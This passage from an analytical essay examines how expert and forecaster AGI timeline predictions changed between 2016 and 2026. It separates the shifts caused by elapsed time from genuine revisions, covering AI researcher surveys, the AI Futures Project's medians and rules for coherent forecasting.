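| Chance by 2047 | 36% | 35% | 50% | +15 points |

The published median moved 13 years, and the extra year is what waiting alone would have added. Even if every respondent had a constant hazard rate, waiting would have added only 15 months, so the shape of the curve makes little difference here.

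The sample is a bigger concern. The 2022 survey had 738 participants who had published at two conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so adding venues probably didn't cause the shift. The mix of question framings didn't cause it either. In 2023, even the group that gave probabilities for fixed years, a framing that always produces later dates, put the median 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both framings combined in 2022.

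Grace and colleagues also tested the change in the number of years people gave in the fixed-probabilities framing for a 50% chance, and found a p-value of 0.0001. Testing years away instead of calendar dates is sensible, because people with constant hazard rates who had not changed their minds would give the same number of years both times.

The forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If hazard rates don't fall, the passage of time alone would have moved these dates up to 15 months later, so changes of mind moved them between one and 2.3 years earlier on average. But this adjustment makes sense only for tasks that AI can't yet do, and the surveys kept all the tasks from 2016, including any that AI could arguably already do.

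The median forecast for the automation of every occupation went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. Unless hazard rates were falling, the six years that passed explain at most six of the 28 years in the first shift. Elapsed time would have pushed the median later, so it can't explain the second shift, which was 48 years earlier. Researchers as a group therefore seem to have revised their forecasts to more than 20 years later and then to about 50 years earlier, although different people answered each time.

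### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have published unusually many dated forecasts. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. In the more recent forecasts, AGI means "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

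The oldest entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which appears in the list as a median of "something like 2070". A constant hazard rate would put the median at 2061, so it is safer to use the original probability. At that rate, the 30% would have fallen to 28% after two years without any change of mind. Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2020 was 40%, which implies an upward revision of about 12 points.

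Lifland's first entry comes with forecasts for several dates. In 2021 his views roughly matched a forecast of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By July 2022 he gave about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. A year without relevant news would have lowered the 2036 forecast by less than a percentage point and moved the median by less than a year, so nearly all of the difference was a change of mind. Lifland attributes it to having badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks.

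The list gives only medians for most later forecasts. The table below assumes that hazard rates don't fall, and follows the AI Futures Project in treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Forecaster and period | Published medians | Carried-forward median | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027, then 2027 | Mid 2027 to mid 2029 | 0 to 2 years earlier |
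| Kokotajlo, April 2025 to January 2026 | 2028, then end of 2030 | Mid 2028 to spring 2029 | 1.7 to 2.5 years later |
| Lifland, July 2022 to January 2024 | 2050, then 2038 | Mid 2050 to early 2052 | 12 to 13.5 years earlier |
| Lifland, January 2024 to April 2025 | 2038, then 2031 | Mid 2038 to late 2039 | 7 to 8 years earlier |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031, then start of 2035 | Mid 2031 to spring 2032 | 2.8 to 3.5 years later |

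Although Kokotajlo's median in the first row stayed at 2027 for two years, he must have come to expect faster progress over that time, unless he had given AGI no chance of arriving in 2023 or 2024.

### From 2028 to the end of 2030

Kokotajlo's shift of about 29 months between April 2025 and January 2026 received the most public attention. The amount of this shift that elapsed time can explain depends on the chance he had given to AGI arriving within those nine months.

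| Shape of the old curve | Chance of AGI in the nine months | Carried-forward median | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early chance | 0% | Mid 2028 | 29 months later |
| Hazard rises in proportion to time | 4% | Mid 2028 | 28 months later |
| Constant hazard | 15% | Spring 2029 | 20 months later |
| Falling hazard ($k = 0.61$) | 25% | End of 2030 | None |

The last row shows what Kokotajlo would have had to believe for waiting to explain the whole change in his forecast. We can rule it out because, in April 2025, he considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. With a constant or falling hazard rate, the most likely year is always the first one, so his hazard rate must have been rising. That makes the first two rows the most realistic. Waiting probably accounts for a few months of the change at most. Rounding matters more, because "2028" could mean any time from January to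 December.

Much of the revision came from rethinking old evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Using Lifland's estimates, about two years of a five-year difference came from assuming that partly automated AI research speeds up progress less than the old model had implied. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and also contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff, and including the computing power needed for experiments, each added about a year. Only 0.6 years came from AI systems improving more slowly than expected on long coding tasks.

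Correcting a modelling mistake counts as a revision because it changes the forecast for reasons other than the passage of time. But it reflects no new evidence about AI, so even a large correction doesn't show that progress has slowed.

### The reversal in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction and moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. We can estimate fairly precisely how the passage of time alone should have changed Kokotajlo's forecast, because in December he had also given a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. Given those probabilities, three months without news should have moved his median two or three months later. Instead it moved to about mid 2029, so his change of mind made the median roughly 20 months earlier.

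The April update gave specific reasons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also lowered, from three years to one, his estimate of the task length an AI would have to manage before it could fully automate coding.

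*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives three points on each author's curve. Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder can be examined more closely because he had given the same three points in December 2025.

| Probability | December 2025 | Carried forward to August 2026 | August 2026 | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mid 2027 | Late 2027 | June 2027 | 5 months earlier |
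| 50% | Mid 2032 | Late 2032 to late 2033 | January 2030 | 3 to 4 years earlier |
| 90% | 2085 | After 2085 | October 2070 | More than 14 years earlier |

The 10% date hardly moved, although the passage of time alone should have pushed it back by about five months. The estimate for the median is a range because Lifland's forecast has a long tail. His hazard rate averages about 12% a year in the five years before the median and only 3% a year after it, and the shift in the median depends on how abruptly the rate drops. For forecasts with such tails, a few months without the event can move the median by more than a year, so the ranges in the earlier table may be too narrow for Lifland.

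Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier, from mid 2028 to November 2027, while four months passed. At a constant hazard rate, the median would have moved four months later if he hadn't changed his mind, so he revised it by about 11 months. The August update describes its authors' timelines as only slightly shorter.

A larger change followed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts on 10 November for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make human AI researchers obsolete. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of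 TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months had passed, so elapsed time explains almost none of this change, and its small effect was in the opposite direction.

### A mode compared with a median

Several newspapers reported the change from 2025 to 2026 as larger than it was. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That year was the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 but that 2027 was still his modal prediction.

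According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared this old mode with an output of the new model. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Moving from a mode of 2027 to a median at the end of 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years, but the median itself had moved by about two and a half. The extra year is the gap between the mode and the median of the old forecast, which existed before anyone changed their mind.

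Waiting also affects a mode differently. Ruling out past dates raises the probability of every remaining date by the same factor, so the most likely year stays the same until it has passed. A comparison of two modes would therefore contain no time decay.

The model output was the date from a single run with every input set to its median value, which can differ a lot from the median of many runs with varying inputs. The website also showed the run with Lifland's inputs by default, and the newspapers took its result to be Kokotajlo's view. The group later changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

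### The same panelists nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem of changing samples by asking the same people the same question twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Its panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

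Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's average rose by only 0.07. The share of experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

Elapsed time should have slightly lowered these averages if people think of each level as something AI either reaches by 2040 or doesn't. Nine months is about a twentieth of the time that was left, so at a constant hazard rate, the chance of reaching any one level would fall by less than two percentage points. Across the four highest levels, this would lower the average by at most 0.07. The experts therefore changed their minds by 0.20 to 0.27 levels, and the superforecasters by 0.39 to 0.46. The lower figures are more realistic, because AI's importance builds up gradually and few people would have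 expected it to climb a whole level within months.

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer. A survey of two separate samples of this size would have shown only the small net change, and could easily have missed even that.

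The panel has forecast the date of AGI only once, so there is no earlier forecast to compare those numbers with, but they can serve as a baseline for its next forecast. If a year passes without AGI or other news, the experts' probability of AGI before 2100 should fall from 80% to 79.7%, and their conditional median of 2050 should shift later by about half a year.

Crowd forecasts on Metaculus are harder to compare because people keep joining and leaving the crowd. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If that date were still 2030 a year later, the crowd would have revised its forecast earlier by up to a year, but the revision might not reflect anyone's change of mind.

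### What spoils the comparison

Many milestones have similar names but quite different dates. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and 2031 for TED-AI. In January 2026, his median for TED-AI was the start of 2035. Someone who compared the old coder date with the new TED-AI date would find a delay of four and a half years instead of three and a half. The early part of Kokotajlo's series also mixes milestones. His November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", and his November 2023 forecast was about AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

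Forecasters who revise their date for one milestone need not revise their date for the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research and not about how quickly automated research would lead to TED-AI. People who doubt short timelines usually doubt the second step, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay it. Someone with that view could move their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier and barely change their date for TED-AI.

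Forecasts may also differ in what they assume. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will stop it from arriving by then. If the forecaster starts to assume that nobody will stop it, the forecast rises ten points to 50% (40% divided by the remaining 80%), even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. The rise would be much larger for a forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely.

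A forecast that assumes no slowdown is also harder to update if one happens, because a year without AGI then provides little evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

### Do the revisions show predictable revision?

If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, perhaps they should have seen it coming. For deadline forecasts, there is an exact rule. If the event has not happened by $t$, a coherent forecaster's new forecast must on average equal the carried-forward one:

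$$E\left[F_{\text{new}}(D) \mid T > t\right] = P(T \le D \mid T > t).$$

A forecaster should therefore expect genuine revisions to average zero, even counting only the futures in which the event hasn't happened. If they expect a different average, their revisions are predictable on average.

A coherent forecaster can expect their median to move later on average, even though they expect no average change in the probability of the event happening by any given deadline. Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow whether an invention has a median wait of 5 years or 100, with even odds and a constant hazard rate in each case. Today's median is 16 years. Tomorrow's will be 5 or 100, which averages 52.5. Medians that keep moving in one direction are therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than deadline probabilities that do the same.

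The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to the dangers of AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He argues that someone who expects to be more worried once they see highly capable AI should be more worried already. Likewise, someone who expects next year's AI systems to persuade them that AGI is close should move their forecast earlier now.

One answer to this argument is that the rule concerns averages, so a forecaster may coherently think a rise much more likely than a fall. For example, a forecast of 40% could have an 80% chance of rising to 45% and a 20% chance of dropping to 20%. Another answer is that people may expect to feel differently when a danger becomes vivid, even though their probabilities already account for it. Neither answer justifies expecting one's probability to rise on average.

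Kokotajlo came close to describing a predictable revision of his own forecast. On 30 December 2025, he wrote that private information pushed him towards shorter timelines, and that he would publish an update within a few months. He wrote, "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines", and the next update did go that way. His statement was coherent if he meant only that his forecast date was more likely to move earlier than later. But if he also expected his probability of AGI by 2030 to rise on average, he should have raised it in December.

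Coherence also limits how often a forecast can rise a long way. If a deadline forecast stands at $p$, the chance that it ever reaches a higher value $q$ is at most $p/q$, because otherwise its average over all possible futures would exceed $p$. In 2021, Lifland gave slightly more than 10% by 2036. By January 2026 his median was the start of 2035, so his forecast for 2036 had passed 50%. Under his 2021 forecast, a rise that large had at most a little more than a one in five chance. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2040 rose from 30% in 2018 to about 80% by December 2025, which had at most a 38% chance. Neither rise is surprising enough to show that the forecaster was incoherent, even before allowing for the changes in definition.

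Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. That looks more like slow updating, and some of his explanations are consistent with it. He had been discounting the views of people in AI because he thought the field attracted those who expect AGI soon, and he attributes a subsequent revision partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. But both he and Kokotajlo then revised their medians to later dates during 2025, and to earlier ones again in 2026. Anyone who expected their next revision to go in the same direction as the last would have been wrong both times.

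Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November 2026 revisions came too late. AI companies had already been reporting how fast their internal work was going, so METR's report should not have been much of a surprise, and people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Todd's finding that most forecasters had expected too little progress supports this. Todd also found that milestones AI company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, so a forecaster who had extended the leaders' dates accordingly would have done well.

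The AI Futures Project's own numbers suggest that the acceleration Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report was a real surprise. Even Kokotajlo's model, the fastest of the project's models, had given it less than a 4% chance. A forecaster can coherently make a large revision after a rare result. If a forecast rises by 30 points in 4% of futures, it needs to fall by only 1.25 points in the others to balance. But the 4% may itself have been a mistake. Lifland and colleagues use part of their update to ask why the model was wrong, and a forecaster who doubts their model should give unusual results a higher probability than the model does.

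Tadepalli believes people have now gone too far, and Mowshowitz also worries that some are overreacting, though he considers the general direction right. If they are correct, the forecasts should later fall by more than the passage of time alone would require. Suppose a member of the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 in November 2026, and it has not arrived by July 2027. With a constant hazard rate, the carried-forward forecast would then be 26%. If the hazard rises steeply through the year, with $k = 3$, it would be 44%. A new forecast of 30% would be a small upward revision in the first case and a substantial downward revision in the second. To tell which it is, we need the forecaster to say now how likely TED-AI is to arrive by July 2027.
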